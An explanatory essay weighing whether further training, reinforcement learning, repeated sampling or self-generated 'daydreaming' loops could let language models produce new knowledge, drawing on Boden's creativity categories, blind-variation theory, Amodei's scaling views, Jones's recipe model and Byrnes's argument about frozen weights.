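# Can more iterations make language models learn and combine new knowledge on their own?

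## What the claim says and what counts as an iteration

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Developers train a model on a very large body of human writing by repeating the same kind of small correction to it an enormous number of times. This has worked well enough to raise the question of what more repetition would achieve. One answer is that today's models, given enough further iterations, will learn and combine what they learn into new knowledge without anyone directing them, roughly as people do.

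Almost every term in that answer is vague. "Iterations" can mean four different processes, one of which leaves the model unchanged. "New knowledge" can mean anything from the result of a sum nobody had done before to the theory of natural selection. "With nobody directing them" might mean that nobody picks the questions, or that nobody checks the answers. Two people can therefore argue about the claim without realizing that they mean different things by it.

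### Training and using a language model

A model's weights are numbers, usually billions of them, that determine its output for a given input. Binz et al. (2025) define language models as statistical models of human language that can predict the next token of a text. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a single character. Given "The capital of France is", the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a well-trained model puts most of the probability on "Paris".

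Training starts from random weights. In one training step, the program feeds the model a batch of text, compares the model's probabilities with the tokens that really came next, and nudges the weights so that those tokens would have been a little more likely. The usual measure of error, the loss, is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the right token. With natural logarithms, a p of 0.25 costs 1.39, a p of 0.5 costs 0.69, and certainty costs nothing. Calculus gives the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and in its simplest form the step is:

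new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope

The learning rate is a small number that keeps any one batch from changing the model too much. Nothing in this procedure refers to truth or novelty. A model that learns some chemistry or arithmetic does so because they help it predict the next token.

An epoch is one full pass through the training data. With a million examples in batches of a thousand, an epoch takes a thousand steps, one per batch. A model has memorised its training cases if it answers only those correctly, and it generalises if it also answers correctly on cases it never saw. Most of the interesting disputes are about when memorisation turns into generalisation.

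Reinforcement learning (RL) usually comes after this. The model writes several attempts at a task, say sixteen solutions to one mathematics problem, and a verifier scores them. The verifier is anything that decides whether an output is right, such as a proof checker, a program test, an experiment, a person or another model. The update then makes the tokens of the successful attempts more likely. If the score is only right or wrong and all sixteen attempts fail, there is no success to reinforce.

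Using a finished model means sampling from it. The program computes the probabilities for the next token, draws one token at random in proportion to them, adds it to the text and repeats, so two runs on the same question can produce different answers. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the answer. The weights stay fixed throughout, even if a user pastes in notes from an earlier session, which changes only the model's input.

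### Four kinds of iteration

The plainest meaning of "more iterations" is more training steps on human text, each of which changes the model's weights. The extra steps may use fresh text, which contains facts the model has not seen, or repeat the old text for further epochs. Repetition adds no facts, so anything new that results must come from reorganising what the weights already store. Researchers have seen small models begin to generalise long after memorising their training examples, an effect called grokking.

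RL steps also change the weights, but the model writes the text and only the score comes from outside. People normally choose the problems and build the verifier, so they still provide a lot of direction even if nobody writes the solutions.

More attempts with fixed weights change nothing in the model at all. What changes is the chance that a good answer turns up somewhere. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct is:

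pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, a hundred attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and a thousand give more than 99.9%. If the chance is zero, more attempts don't help. A person or program also still has to find the correct answer among the thousand. Longer agent runs also count as this kind of iteration. An agent is a model inside a program that lets it search, run code and act over many turns. Its attempts are not independent, because each result is added to the text the model uses to produce its next move. A long run can therefore build on its own partial results, but it doesn't change the model's weights.

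In a self-training loop, the model writes something, a filter removes the bad material, and the model trains on the rest, which changes its weights. This overlaps with RL, which also trains on the model's own attempts. A useful way to distinguish them is by how much of the loop people still supply. In the purest self-training loop, the model produces the questions and the grades as well as the answers. The writer Gwern Branwen has proposed a loop of this kind, called daydreaming, in which a model pairs random concepts and keeps the good links.

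The comparison with people is awkward here because people do not separate these phases. Working out a proof slightly changes a person's brain. In a machine, the equivalent is called continual learning, which means lasting improvement after the main training has ended, without the loss of earlier abilities. Extra attempts cannot provide that unless their results are used to update the model's weights. They can still produce a discovery, which people may then learn from even though the model does not.

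### Grades of new knowledge

The blogger Andy Masley thinks the claim that AI cannot create new knowledge is plainly false. He defines knowledge as justified true belief, which is a standard but disputed definition in philosophy. He asked Claude to estimate how many restaurant avocado toasts would equal the cost of renovating Union Station in Washington, DC. Claude answered roughly half a billion and gave sources. The answer appears to be true, and very likely nobody had believed it before. Two web searches and a division would have produced the same answer, and Masley readily acknowledges that new knowledge in this sense is very easy to make.

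He suspects that people who deny it are thinking of new concepts, where he is much closer to the sceptics. He finds it hard to imagine a model inventing negative numbers if nothing in its training data had ever implied that they exist. So the argument works well against the sweeping denial, but it doesn't refute the more interesting claim that models can't invent new concepts.

The usual vocabulary for saying more than "easy" and "hard" comes from Margaret Boden of the University of Sussex, who used ideas from AI to study human creativity. In *Creativity in a Nutshell* (2004), she defines creativity as the ability to come up with ideas that are new, surprising and valuable, and distinguishes two kinds of newness. An idea is psychologically creative if it is new to the person who has it, and historically creative if, as far as anyone can tell, nobody had it before. In her example, a girl of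 twelve who has never read *Macbeth* compares sleep to someone mending a frayed sleeve. Shakespeare had the idea first, but it is still psychologically creative because the girl came up with it herself.

Boden also distinguishes three ways of reaching a new idea. Combinational creativity means joining familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when a physicist compares an atom to the solar system. Exploratory creativity means finding new ideas that the rules of an existing style of thought, which she calls a conceptual space, already allowed. Transformational creativity means changing those rules. Her best example is in *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009). As long as chemists assumed that organic molecules were strings of carbon atoms, they could not think of benzene as a ring. Friedrich von Kekulé dropped that assumption, which opened up a whole field of chemistry.

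With these distinctions, "new knowledge" falls into four grades.

- New to the model. A model adds 48,317 and 26,954 and gets 75,271, though that sum appeared nowhere in its training text. Anyone with a pencil could have done it. In Boden's terms this is psychological novelty only.
- A consequence that nobody had derived. Masley's toast estimate sits here, at the very bottom of what is new to the world. It is exploration: the two prices and the rules of division were there already.
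- A new combination of known ideas. William Harvey's description of the heart as a pump, which Boden counts as combinational, joined two things that people already understood.
- A new concept. The benzene ring is one, and so is the negative number. Before the change, the idea had no place in the existing scheme.

These grades measure how far a result is from what existed before, and they are a poor guide to its worth or difficulty. A proof of a famous conjecture and the price of the station in toast are both "a consequence that nobody had derived". Boden says that most of what even historically creative artists and scientists do is exploration, including Mozart and Crick and Watson. The lower boundary of the top grade is also unclear, because any change of rule, however small, permits something that the old rules excluded. Somebody has to judge whether a given change is a tweak or a transformation.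 Boden notes that some writers go further and treat transformation as exploration one level up.

Researchers have applied Boden's scheme to language models unevenly. *Universe of Thoughts* (2025) turns it into search operations for a model's reasoning. Combination changes where the model gets a solution's structure, exploration changes the candidate solution under fixed rules, and transformation changes the rules that decide which solutions are allowed. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (2025) uses Boden's categories to build tests of next-token prediction, but covers only combination and exploration. It understandably omits transformation, since it is hard to write an answer key for an idea that the test's rules do not allow. Good results on such tests are therefore little evidence about whether a model can form new concepts.

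*We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (2025), a commentary from the research organisation RAND, sets an even stricter standard. It requires an idea that people can grasp once it is explained and can then build on, as they did with Darwin's and Einstein's ideas. As of June 2025, its author had found no example from a language model. A correct result that people can't understand would fail this test but could still count as knowledge in all four grades.

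### What "randomly" can mean

People who make the claim often add that the model will combine its knowledge "randomly", and that human inventiveness works the same way. The serious version of this idea goes back to the psychologist Donald Campbell, who in 1960 published a theory of creative thought as blind variation and selective retention. In his theory, a mind produces many trial ideas, tests them, and keeps the few that work. Campbell calls this process "fundamental to all inductive achievements, to all genuine increases in knowledge", in a passage quoted in Cziko's *Without Miracles*.

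Blind variation need not be random, though. Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, points out that Campbell never required randomness, and admits that his own earlier work wrongly equated it with blindness. Kronfeldner (2009), in *Darwinian 'blind' hypothesis formation revisited*, separates three meanings of "blind" that are often confused. Variation is random, in the strict sense, if every trial is equally likely. It is undirected if what makes an idea useful has no influence on whether the idea occurs, which is how biologists think of mutation. It is unjustified if nobody can tell in advance whether the idea will prove worthwhile.

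A language model's samples are blind only in the last of these senses. They are not strictly random, because some tokens are far more probable than others. They are not undirected either, because the prompt states the problem and training has favoured text that suits the prompt. But an output's quality is unknown until something checks it. The same is largely true of a scientist's hunch. *The Principle of Blind Variation* adds that informed guesses themselves come from earlier trial and error. On that view, a model trained on human writing starts with the results of a great many people's trials.

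Simonton puts numbers on the idea. Let p be the probability that an idea comes up at once, u its eventual usefulness, and v how far its creator already knew that it would be useful, each between 0 and 1. Its creativity is then:

c = (1 − p) × u × (1 − v)

An idea with p = 0.1, u = 0.9 and v = 0.5 scores about 0.41. Someone who solves a quadratic equation with the standard formula scores zero, because the method was certain to work and v is therefore 1. James Watson tried four possible ways for the DNA bases to pair and knew that one of them had to fit, so v was about a quarter for each. The more creative an idea is by this definition, the less its creator could have known beforehand about whether it would work, and the more it needs a test afterwards.

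Kronfeldner objects that hardly anyone would deny that creativity is "blind" in this weak sense. Simonton concedes that the theory can look like a tautology once it follows from a definition of creativity, though he thinks it still makes testable predictions. Kronfeldner's objection seems to me to apply to the claim about language models too, because we can't work out how many tries a discovery will take just from knowing that it involves trying things whose worth is unknown.

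Two of Cziko's examples get closer to that. A thief with a stolen bank card has 10,000 possible PINs to try, and a wrong PIN gives no hint about the right one. A farmer looking for the best amount of fertiliser learns from each harvest whether to use more or less next time. Both use trial and error, but only the farmer makes cumulative progress. Independent attempts by a fixed model are like the thief's search, or slightly worse, since the model may repeat its failures. RL steps and long agent runs can be like the farmer's search if the verifier gives partial credit or some attempts succeed.

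### The random word generator

A common objection to counting a model's discoveries one by one is that a program printing random words would eventually print a profound scientific insight, yet nobody would call the program insightful. It would probably take extremely long, since a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^200 strings of fifty words, but the objection doesn't depend on the time needed. Producing an insight once is different from producing insights at a useful rate, and both are different from recognising them, which the random program cannot do.

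Boden made the same point about older programs. A computer can combine pairs of ideas forever, but it is hard to generate and prune the pairs so that many of them are worth having. In 2009 she thought this made combination the hardest of her three types of creativity for AI, because programs lacked the rich store of knowledge that people use to see why a pairing is apt. Language models have a much larger store than the programs she described, but that doesn't show that they prune well.

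The objection also affects who gets the credit. If a scientist frames the problem, supplies most of the hints and picks the best of ten answers, the scientist did the selecting and provided a fair part of the variation. The objection does not show that a language model is nearly as bad as the generator. A low success rate is also not a flaw in itself. Thomas Edison's test filaments for the light bulb often failed at least one requirement, and on Simonton's account highly creative ideas should be rare for anybody. The quantity to measure is the total effort needed to get a good idea, including the effort of checking all the bad ones.

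### The claim in testable form

The claim divides into at least six separate claims when we distinguish the kinds of iteration and the grades of novelty, and any of them could be true while the others are false.

1. More training steps on the same examples take a model from memorisation to generalisation. The test is to keep training after the model has every training example right, and to watch its score on examples held back from training.
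2. A model that learned two facts from separate texts can join them to answer a question that needs both. The test needs facts that no training text states together, or else the model may simply have read the answer.
3. More RL steps give a model abilities that it did not have before. Here the comparison is with the earlier model given a great many attempts: if the earlier model also solves the problem somewhere in those attempts, RL has made an old ability more reliable.
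4. More attempts or longer runs with fixed weights yield results that are new to the world, at a useful rate. A fair count includes the failures, the cost of checking and the human help.
5. A model can improve over many rounds by training on ideas that it generated and filtered itself. The thing to look for is whether the gains continue when people stop supplying the questions and the grades.
6. Some form of iteration leads a model to a concept that was absent from its training text and from its prompt. The cleanest test would remove a known concept from the training data, train a model on what is left, and see whether the concept comes back.

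## The case that more iterations will produce new knowledge

Two arguments support the claim. The first is that a model that trains for long enough will find general rules that apply beyond the text it learned them from. The second is that new ideas are mostly combinations of old ones, so a model that keeps combining what it knows and saves the good results will eventually find something new. The two arguments rely on different kinds of iteration, so evidence against one may do little to weaken the other.

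### Longer training

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, wrote in 2017 that clever new methods matter much less than a few plain quantities, including the length of training. Early in 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in the interview *Dario Amodei*, that he still believed this. Length of training is one of seven items on his list, so he doesn't claim that more steps would be enough on their own. The other six are the amount of computation, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, an objective that can keep scaling, and two related to numerical stability.

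If we add steps about storage space and about the limits of human text, his position becomes a full argument:

1. Predicting varied text well requires a model to solve many of the problems that the text is about.
2. A model has too little room to store every case, so training favours rules over lookup.
3. A rule also gives answers to cases that nobody has written down.
4. More training steps find more rules, including rules that different subjects share without anyone having noticed.
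5. RL rewards answers for being right and not for resembling human text, so human text no longer sets the limit.

If all five are true, enough training will give a model correct answers that nobody had before.

Amodei explained to Patel in August 2023, in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, why prediction requires problem-solving. If a text reads "two plus two equals", the model needs the answer to predict the next word. If Mary leaves something in a room and Chuck removes it without her seeing, the model has to infer what Mary thinks. Solving such problems greatly reduces the loss. For the sum 48,317 + 26,954, a model that can predict only that the answer has five digits gives the right one a probability of about 1 in 90,000, for a loss of 11.4, while a model that can add has a loss close to zero.

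The same sum shows why rules save space. There are 8.1 billion ordered pairs of five-digit numbers, so a table of their sums would need 8.1 billion entries. Meta's Llama 3 8B has only 8 billion weights for everything it has learned. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a university textbook (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), reports that the model was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At about 1,875 tokens per weight, it can't have stored all of that text word for word.

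Limited space doesn't guarantee that a model will learn the right rules, though, because it can also save space by dropping rare facts or learning a rough approximation that usually works. The pressure to save space also varies widely between models. GPT-3 had only about 1.7 training tokens per weight, roughly a thousandth of Llama's figure. Further epochs don't increase this pressure, because repeating the same text adds no new cases to store.

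To support the step from rules to unseen cases, Amodei recalls OpenAI's early models. GPT-1 learned from a narrow set of text, much of it fan fiction as he recalls, and did poorly on other kinds of writing. GPT-2 learned from web pages that people had linked to on Reddit. Given a list of house sizes and prices, it could continue the pattern, which amounts to a rough linear regression, although it had never seen that exact list. This is decent evidence that models pick up usable rules. But Amodei credits the breadth of the text, which he lists separately from the length of training. People also already knew about regression, so the example shows a model applying a known rule to new numbers rather than finding a new one.

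The premise most open to doubt is that a model keeps learning more rules as it trains for more steps. This is an empirical claim, and the earlier premises do not guarantee it. Amodei suggests that a model learns common patterns first, such as the order of nouns and verbs, and then ever subtler ones, though he calls this explanation hand-waving. He offers one observation in its favour. While a model is learning to add, its probability for the right answer may climb from one in a million to one in a thousand, halving its loss on those answers from 13.8 to 6.9, long before it gets any sums right. More steps can therefore improve a model for a long time before its test score rises.

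In their textbook, van Duijn and colleagues put forward the more radical version, in which the text stays the same and only the number of steps grows. They write that grokking, the late jump from memorising to generalising, suggests that extra steps might produce understanding without more data. This is attractive because developers are running out of good human text. The textbook lists it as one of several possibilities, alongside more efficient model designs, more computation when a model is in use, and model-generated text.

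The grokking experiments mostly used small models, and there are two reasons for caution in applying their results to large ones. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) points out that most language models go through their training data only about once, not hundreds of times. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) adds that in large-scale training, performance on new cases normally follows performance on training cases closely. Grokking is a late jump that closes a wide gap between the two, so if a large model has no such gap, it is unclear what the jump would consist of.

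More fresh text has a much better record, and the textbook gives a formula for what it buys. Researchers fitted the loss of more than 400 models with N weights and D training tokens, and got:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

For Chinchilla, a 2022 model with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the three terms are 1.69, 0.08 and 0.16. Doubling the text would reduce the last term to 0.13, and ten times as much text would reduce it to 0.09. No amount of text or weights removes the 1.69, which is usually read as the part of human writing that nobody could predict. The formula has no separate term for a second pass through the same text.

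These gains look tiny, but Amodei suggested to Patel that the last small improvements in prediction might be the difference between a physics paper by Einstein and one by some other physicist. But he also said that most of the loss comes from ordinary tokens, so training might mostly improve predictions of those and neglect the rare ones that matter, for example in advanced programming. He didn't expect that, but said it would be his explanation if scaling stopped working. The formula predicts the average loss and not which abilities come with it, so it can't be used to tell which of the two will happen.

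The remaining option is RL, which can reward a model for a better answer than the one in the text. Next-token prediction never does this, and it rewards a model for repeating a common human mistake wherever the text contains one. But it doesn't strictly limit a model to human level, because text also reports things like the results of experiments, and predicting those takes more than predicting how the writer thinks. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, got much of its strength from RL, by playing against itself.

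Amodei told Patel that RL on language models now scales the way training on text did. He said performance on mathematics contests and a wide variety of other tasks is log-linear in the length of training, so each tenfold increase in training adds about the same number of points. If going from 1,000 steps to 10,000 adds ten points, gaining another ten requires training to 100,000 steps. He expects RL on enough different tasks to lead to general skill, as training on broad text did for GPT-2.

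He is about 90% confident that a "country of geniuses in a data center" will exist within ten years. Some of his doubt is about tasks whose results are hard to check, such as making a fundamental discovery like CRISPR, the gene-editing method. So the argument's most prominent defender, whose company sells the models, is least sure about the kind of result the argument predicts. He still thinks that skills learned on checkable tasks already carry over substantially to other tasks. RL would need a large carry-over to produce new science in fields without a quick test, and whether RL adds abilities at all is still disputed.

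Amodei also places the training of language models somewhere between human learning and human evolution. He calls it a puzzle that models need trillions of tokens when people learn from far fewer words.

### Patel's question

In the 2023 interview, Patel asked why models that had memorised nearly all of human knowledge hadn't made a single new connection that led to a discovery. He thought a moderately intelligent person who knew that much would notice that two different things cause the same symptom and see a possible cure.

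Amodei replied that models showed ordinary creativity, such as writing a sonnet in the style of Cormac McCarthy, but weren't yet skilled enough to make big discoveries. He thought they were close, especially in biology, where knowing many facts matters more than in physics. But he admitted that he couldn't really explain why their advantage in knowledge hadn't already led to such discoveries.

The economist Tyler Cowen repeated the question on his blog Marginal Revolution, in *Dwarkesh’s Question* (2025), and said that Patel had received no good answers. In 2023 Cowen had joked that the models had made discoveries and people just hadn't asked for them, but by 2025 he was less sure.

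### The daydreaming loop

Gwern Branwen's answer is that models lack something besides skill. Gwern, in *LLM Daydreaming*, starts from Patel's question and ends with a proposal for a program that looks for new connections when nobody has asked it anything. His argument has roughly these premises:

1. Models know an enormous amount and yet have made no breakthrough.
2. Human discoverers have two faculties that models lack: they go on learning, and they go on thinking when they have no task.
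3. Many valuable ideas join two things that nobody had a reason to put together.
4. It is easier to recognise a good combination than to produce one.
5. Every good combination becomes material for further ones, so the supply is hard to exhaust.

Gwern wrote this in 2025, and mathematical results that models produced in 2026 have made his starting premise out of date. These results weaken his diagnosis more than his proposal. They suggest that models can make discoveries without daydreaming, but daydreaming might still be a good way to find connections that nobody thought to ask about.

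Gwern's first argument that models are missing faculties is that their weights are fixed. He compares a finished model to a person with anterograde amnesia, who can't form new memories, and says he knows of no such person who has produced a major novelty. He notes that developers could let a model keep learning during use, but generally don't. Amodei, however, told Patel that a model can already take in a million tokens at once, which would take a person days or weeks to read, and that this together with ordinary training might be enough. On his view, then, the amnesia matters less than Gwern thinks, as long as the model can read good notes.

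Gwern gives jokes, worries and forgotten words that come to mind unprompted as examples of thinking that never stops. He says the idea for the essay came to him this way while he was writing about the aesthetics of video games. He connects these moments with the default mode network, brain regions that are active when a person isn't concentrating on anything in particular. From his own experience, he infers that this search is unconscious, uses a lot of resources and largely stops during focused work. Much of this is introspection, and he says he doesn't know how the brain does it. He offers the loop as an example of what an explanation could look like.

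For a language model, the loop would work like this:

1. The program picks two items at random from a store of facts and ideas.
2. A generator, which is a model with suitable instructions, looks for a connection that isn't obvious. The two items might be analogous, or involve the same problem in different fields, or contradict each other in a revealing way.
3. A critic, which can be another copy of the model, scores the result from 1 to 10 for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
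4. If the result passes, the program puts it into the store, where it can become half of a later pair. Developers can also train the model on it.

Gwern's example of a hit is the pun that you can buy kohl, the eye make-up, at Kohl's, the American department store. It shows that combining two loosely related items can produce something amusing, but also how low the bar for "interesting" can be. A pun is easier to check than a proposed cure, which needs a trial. Gwern wonders whether someone outside the loop must review ideas before the system saves them, since a search like this tends to find ideas that its critic wrongly rates highly.

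Most pairs lead nowhere, so the search is expensive. Gwern guesses from the human case that the ratio of background search to ordinary work is at most about 20 to 1. He also says that a good version might make each task a hundred times more expensive. He measured neither figure, and they differ by a factor of five, so they are best treated only as a warning that the cost would be high.

Few customers would pay even twenty times the price for an occasional insight. Gwern therefore expects AI companies to run the search themselves and use the results to train small, cheap models. A daydreaming model would also produce new text for longer training just as human-written text runs short.

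### How many ideas there are to combine

The loop needs a supply of combinations that doesn't run out. With n stored ideas, there are n choices for one member of a pair and n − 1 for the other, and the order doesn't matter. The number of pairs is therefore:

n(n − 1) / 2

A thousand ideas make 499,500 pairs, and a million make about 500 billion. Each useful combination a model stores becomes a new idea that can pair with all n existing ideas, adding n new pairs.

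Whether the process keeps going depends on how often a pair of ideas is worth keeping. Suppose one pair in 10,000 is. A loop that starts with 1,000 ideas will find about fifty such hits among its original pairs and a handful more among the new ones, then stop. A loop that starts with 100,000 ideas will keep going indefinitely, because each hit adds 100,000 pairs, which contain ten more hits on average.

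An endless supply of pairs to check does not by itself make discovery accelerate. If the program can check a million pairs a day and one in ten thousand is a hit, it will find a hundred hits a day whether a billion or a trillion pairs are waiting. Gwern describes the feedback as compounding. For the rate of discovery to compound too, the program would need more and more computation, or its discoveries would have to be better material for new pairs than the ideas it started with.

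Gwern claims that good combinations need not run out, relying on a model by the economist Charles Jones. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) treats ideas as recipes made from N ingredients. Each ingredient is either included or left out, so there are 2^N possible recipes. The value of each recipe is drawn at random from the same fixed distribution, and the economy uses only the best recipe found so far.

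Easy improvements come first in this model. After K draws, the chance that the next one beats the record is about 1/K, just as record temperatures become rarer the longer people measure them. If higher values are exponentially rarer, the best value found grows in proportion to log K, so going from a thousand draws to a million only doubles it.

But if people evaluate every combination of N ingredients, then the number they evaluate is K = 2^N and log K = N × log 2, so the value of the best recipe grows in proportion to N. The exponential growth in combinations exactly offsets the growing difficulty of finding a better one. If the number of ingredients grows by 2% a year, so does the value of the best recipe.

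Gwern's loop doesn't automatically get this result, because it tries pairs. There are about n²/2 pairs of n ideas, and the logarithm of that is only about 2 log n. If the number of ideas grows by 2% a year, the best pair improves by a fixed amount each year, which is a shrinking percentage of the total. Gwern replies that pairs can build up to larger combinations. If two ideas out of three make an interesting pair, the loop stores the pair, and the third idea can join later. Gutenberg's press, Jones's example, combined movable type, paper, ink, advances in metallurgy and a wine press, and could perhaps have come together this way. The loop would miss combinations whose parts look pointless until they are all together. Gwern thinks these may be too rare to worry about, but Jones includes them all in the calculation.

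Jones's result also depends on growth in the number of researchers and on how rare very good ideas are. The number of ingredients keeps growing exponentially only because the number of researchers does. For a loop, the equivalent would be ever more computation. If the values of ideas follow a normal distribution, growth is steady but half as fast as with an exponential distribution. With a lognormal distribution, which has more very high values, growth speeds up without limit, which is the "explosion of innovation" that Gwern mentions. With a Gompertz distribution, where high values are even rarer than in a normal distribution, trying every combination still gives only a fixed improvement each year. Nobody can tell by reasoning alone which of these distributions describes scientific ideas.

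Patent records support the more modest premise that inventions are often combinations. Jones cites research in which the share of American patents based on a new combination of existing technologies rose from half in the 1800s to more than three quarters in recent decades. But patents record only the combinations that somebody thought worth filing. Jones also repeats a remark attributed to the economist George Akerlof, who asked whether most possible combinations weren't like chicken ice cream. The premise in Gwern's argument most open to doubt is therefore that random pairs contain enough good ideas for a critic to find them at a tolerable cost. This has to be tested, because the number of possible pairs doesn't show how many are good.

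### Attempts to build the loop

At least three programmers have built something like it. None of them reports a long run in which stored ideas were used to produce new ones, so their results are evidence about whether pairing works at all, but not about whether the gains compound.

The earliest attempt predates Gwern's essay. In *AI note garden*, Smus describes a program that has run nightly since late 2021, picking two of his notes and prompting GPT-3 to connect them. After about a hundred outputs, he found them usually nonsensical and sometimes funny. Given a shopping list for Ikea and a note on political debates in virtual reality, GPT-3 generated the false claim that Norwegians call the shop the "Freedom Store" because it hid people during the German occupation, although Ikea is Swedish and was founded only in 1943. The program had no critic, and GPT-3 was far weaker than current models,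 so these results are little evidence of how well the loop would work today. Smus did find that seeing two random notes together could prompt him to make a new connection himself.

In *Practical notes on getting LLMs to generate new ideas*, Goedecke found that 2025 models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4 tended to produce vague links. A model asked to combine fungal networks with touch screens might propose screens that "leverage the networked nature of mycelium", with no useful account of what that would mean. Even sampling facts at random was difficult, because asking repeatedly for a fact produced the same small set. He eventually requested twenty facts at a time about one discipline after another and assembled the list by hand.

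The system improved when he restricted it to mechanisms and gave it a specific problem. He also chose a subject he knew well, because otherwise he often couldn't tell whether an idea was good. It produced "a few genuinely novel ideas" that he hadn't thought of and found promising, though he doesn't say how many bad ones came with them. This is mildly encouraging for recombination, but less so for recombination without direction, because the changes that improved the system put a person back in charge of choosing the problem and judging the ideas.

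A programmer known as zby tested whether models could reinvent Gwern's loop from a supplied set of concepts. *DayDreaming Dagster Pipeline* reports that DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both available before mid-2025, did so in several essays. Models scored the essays, and zby advises readers to check the best ones themselves. But zby already knew the answer when assembling the concepts, whereas a random loop would first have to pick the right ones out of its whole store.

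## The case that iteration alone will not

In 2026, Steven Byrnes and Tom Zahavy each argued that repetition is not enough, but they disputed different parts of the claim. Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that a model with fixed weights can't go on learning as people do, however much it reads or writes. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that language models can't invent new premises, such as the starting assumptions of a physical theory. Neither gives a reason to think that models can't prove new theorems from premises they already have.

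### Copying a learner

Amodei told Patel that models might not need continual learning if their context window, the amount of text they can read at once, were large enough. Byrnes thinks this treats learning as keeping track of information, when a learner also has to build new ways of thinking. His examples of real learners are the human brain, DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero, and the deep Q network, a 2013 program that learned to play Atari games. They build new skills on earlier ones and discover things that nobody showed them. He says no set of notes could replace the twenty years a fifteen-year-old spends becoming a leading expert.

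Language models get much of their ability by imitating human text, so one might hope that a good enough imitation of people would include their ability to learn. Byrnes argues that it wouldn't:

1. A learner improves by changing its weights (or its brain) a great many times, and later changes build on earlier ones.
2. Imitation training shows a model the learner's outputs and adjusts the model until it predicts them well.
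3. After that, the model's weights stay fixed. To keep up with the learner, it would have to work out the effect of millions of further weight changes using only the temporary values it computes as it reads and writes.
4. A language model can simulate a few such changes in this way, but nowhere near millions.
5. So it can copy what the learner did at the stages it saw, but it can't go on improving as the learner would.

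Suppose a model of this kind watches the Atari program improve from random play over a million rounds. Byrnes predicts that, once the model's weights are frozen, it won't keep improving over the next ten million moves and end up playing far better than anything it watched. Similarly, he thinks a model can imitate a man called Joe as he is today, or after a month of studying some new mathematics, but not Joe spending years building a field that the training text doesn't contain.

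Most of the argument rests on step 4. A perfect imitator would compare every possible program with the evidence and eventually find and run the learner's own program, but no real computer could carry out that search. Training a language model searches only among the computations its network can perform. Byrnes doesn't calculate how many weight changes such a network could simulate, so step 4 is an unproven judgement about what is practical.

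Some experiments seem to contradict Byrnes. Researchers have trained models on the complete learning histories of other programs, and some report that the model learned how to learn. Byrnes compares such a model to someone who watches a friend take twenty tries to beat an opponent in a video game, then beats it in two. The watcher has learned how to beat that opponent, which is much less than learning how to learn. He suggests a better test, in which the recording stops while the original program is still mediocre and researchers see whether the model trained on it outperforms everything in the recording. He found no model that did so in the papers he has examined. The test should be easy to run for a simple game, and a clear success would be strong evidence against his view.

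### A textbook from an unknown science

Byrnes applies the argument to science with a thought experiment. A language model is trained on text that contains no linear algebra and nothing that depends on it, then given one or more linear algebra textbooks in its context window. He strongly predicts that the model couldn't answer hard questions that the books don't answer, or take the subject further.

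His reason is that a model reads each token by passing it through a stack of layers, perhaps eighty of them, and each layer can use only the results of the layers below it. The concepts of linear algebra also build on one another. Understanding eigenvectors requires matrix multiplication, which requires matrices. A model that already has these concepts in its weights can use them at once, but a model that hasn't learned them has to construct them all in one pass through its layers. It has to do this again for the next token, because its weights haven't changed. A student would need weeks with the same book, but her brain would change as she read, and the sentences would gradually make sense.

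Critics answer that this ignores chain of thought. When a model writes down a conclusion, the bottom layers can use what the top layers computed. With 80 layers and 10,000 tokens of reasoning, a calculation can pass through 800,000 layers in sequence. But a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, far less than the thousands of numbers the layers pass to one another. The critics think RL could teach a model to write notes it can absorb quickly, and to try a different explanation when one fails.

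Byrnes replies that the notes are just more text like the textbook, which already contains good explanations, and that the model reads them with the same unchanged weights. This argument seems incomplete to me, because notes can record results as well as explanations. Once a model has worked out that a matrix has the eigenvalues 2 and 5, it can use those numbers without repeating the derivation. Byrnes grants that a model could in principle follow rules mechanically like this, but he doesn't think it would understand the subject well enough to extend it, and nobody has tested this.

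*CL-bench* (2026) comes somewhat close. Experts wrote texts containing knowledge that is either very obscure or not on the public internet, along with tasks that require it. On a sample of 1,000 tasks, GPT-5.1's success rate dropped sharply to 0.9% when the researchers took the texts away, so with the texts, a model with fixed weights was using knowledge it didn't have before. But the texts average only about 10,400 tokens, according to *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026), and new rules or procedures can be made of familiar concepts. Success on such tasks therefore shows that models can learn from what they read, but not that they could build up a science whose basic ideas are all new to them. *Agentic Context Learning* also tested twelve methods meant to help models learn from these texts, and they did little better than giving the model the whole text.

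### Reinforcement learning and training loops

Another objection is that developers now train models with RL as well as imitation. As RL tasks get longer, they increasingly reward learning something early in a task and using it later. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) provides some support for this, finding that RL with checkable rewards can improve how agents use their stored experience.

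Byrnes believes that imitation still supplies most of a language model's ability, but his argument doesn't depend on this. Once RL stops, the weights are fixed again, and the model faces the same limit on what it can simulate. While RL is running, the weights change at each step in response to success and failure, which is how his own examples of real learners work. The objection therefore fails for a finished model, but his argument gives no reason to expect RL steps to stop producing new abilities.

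The best reply accepts his point and adds a training loop. A model works on a problem and writes down what it learned, and a program then trains the model on that text. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) proposes a similar loop, which extracts lessons from a model's experience in use and gives them to a copy of the model as input. It then trains the original, which doesn't see the lessons, to behave like the copy. This stores the lessons in the weights and frees the context window for new ones.

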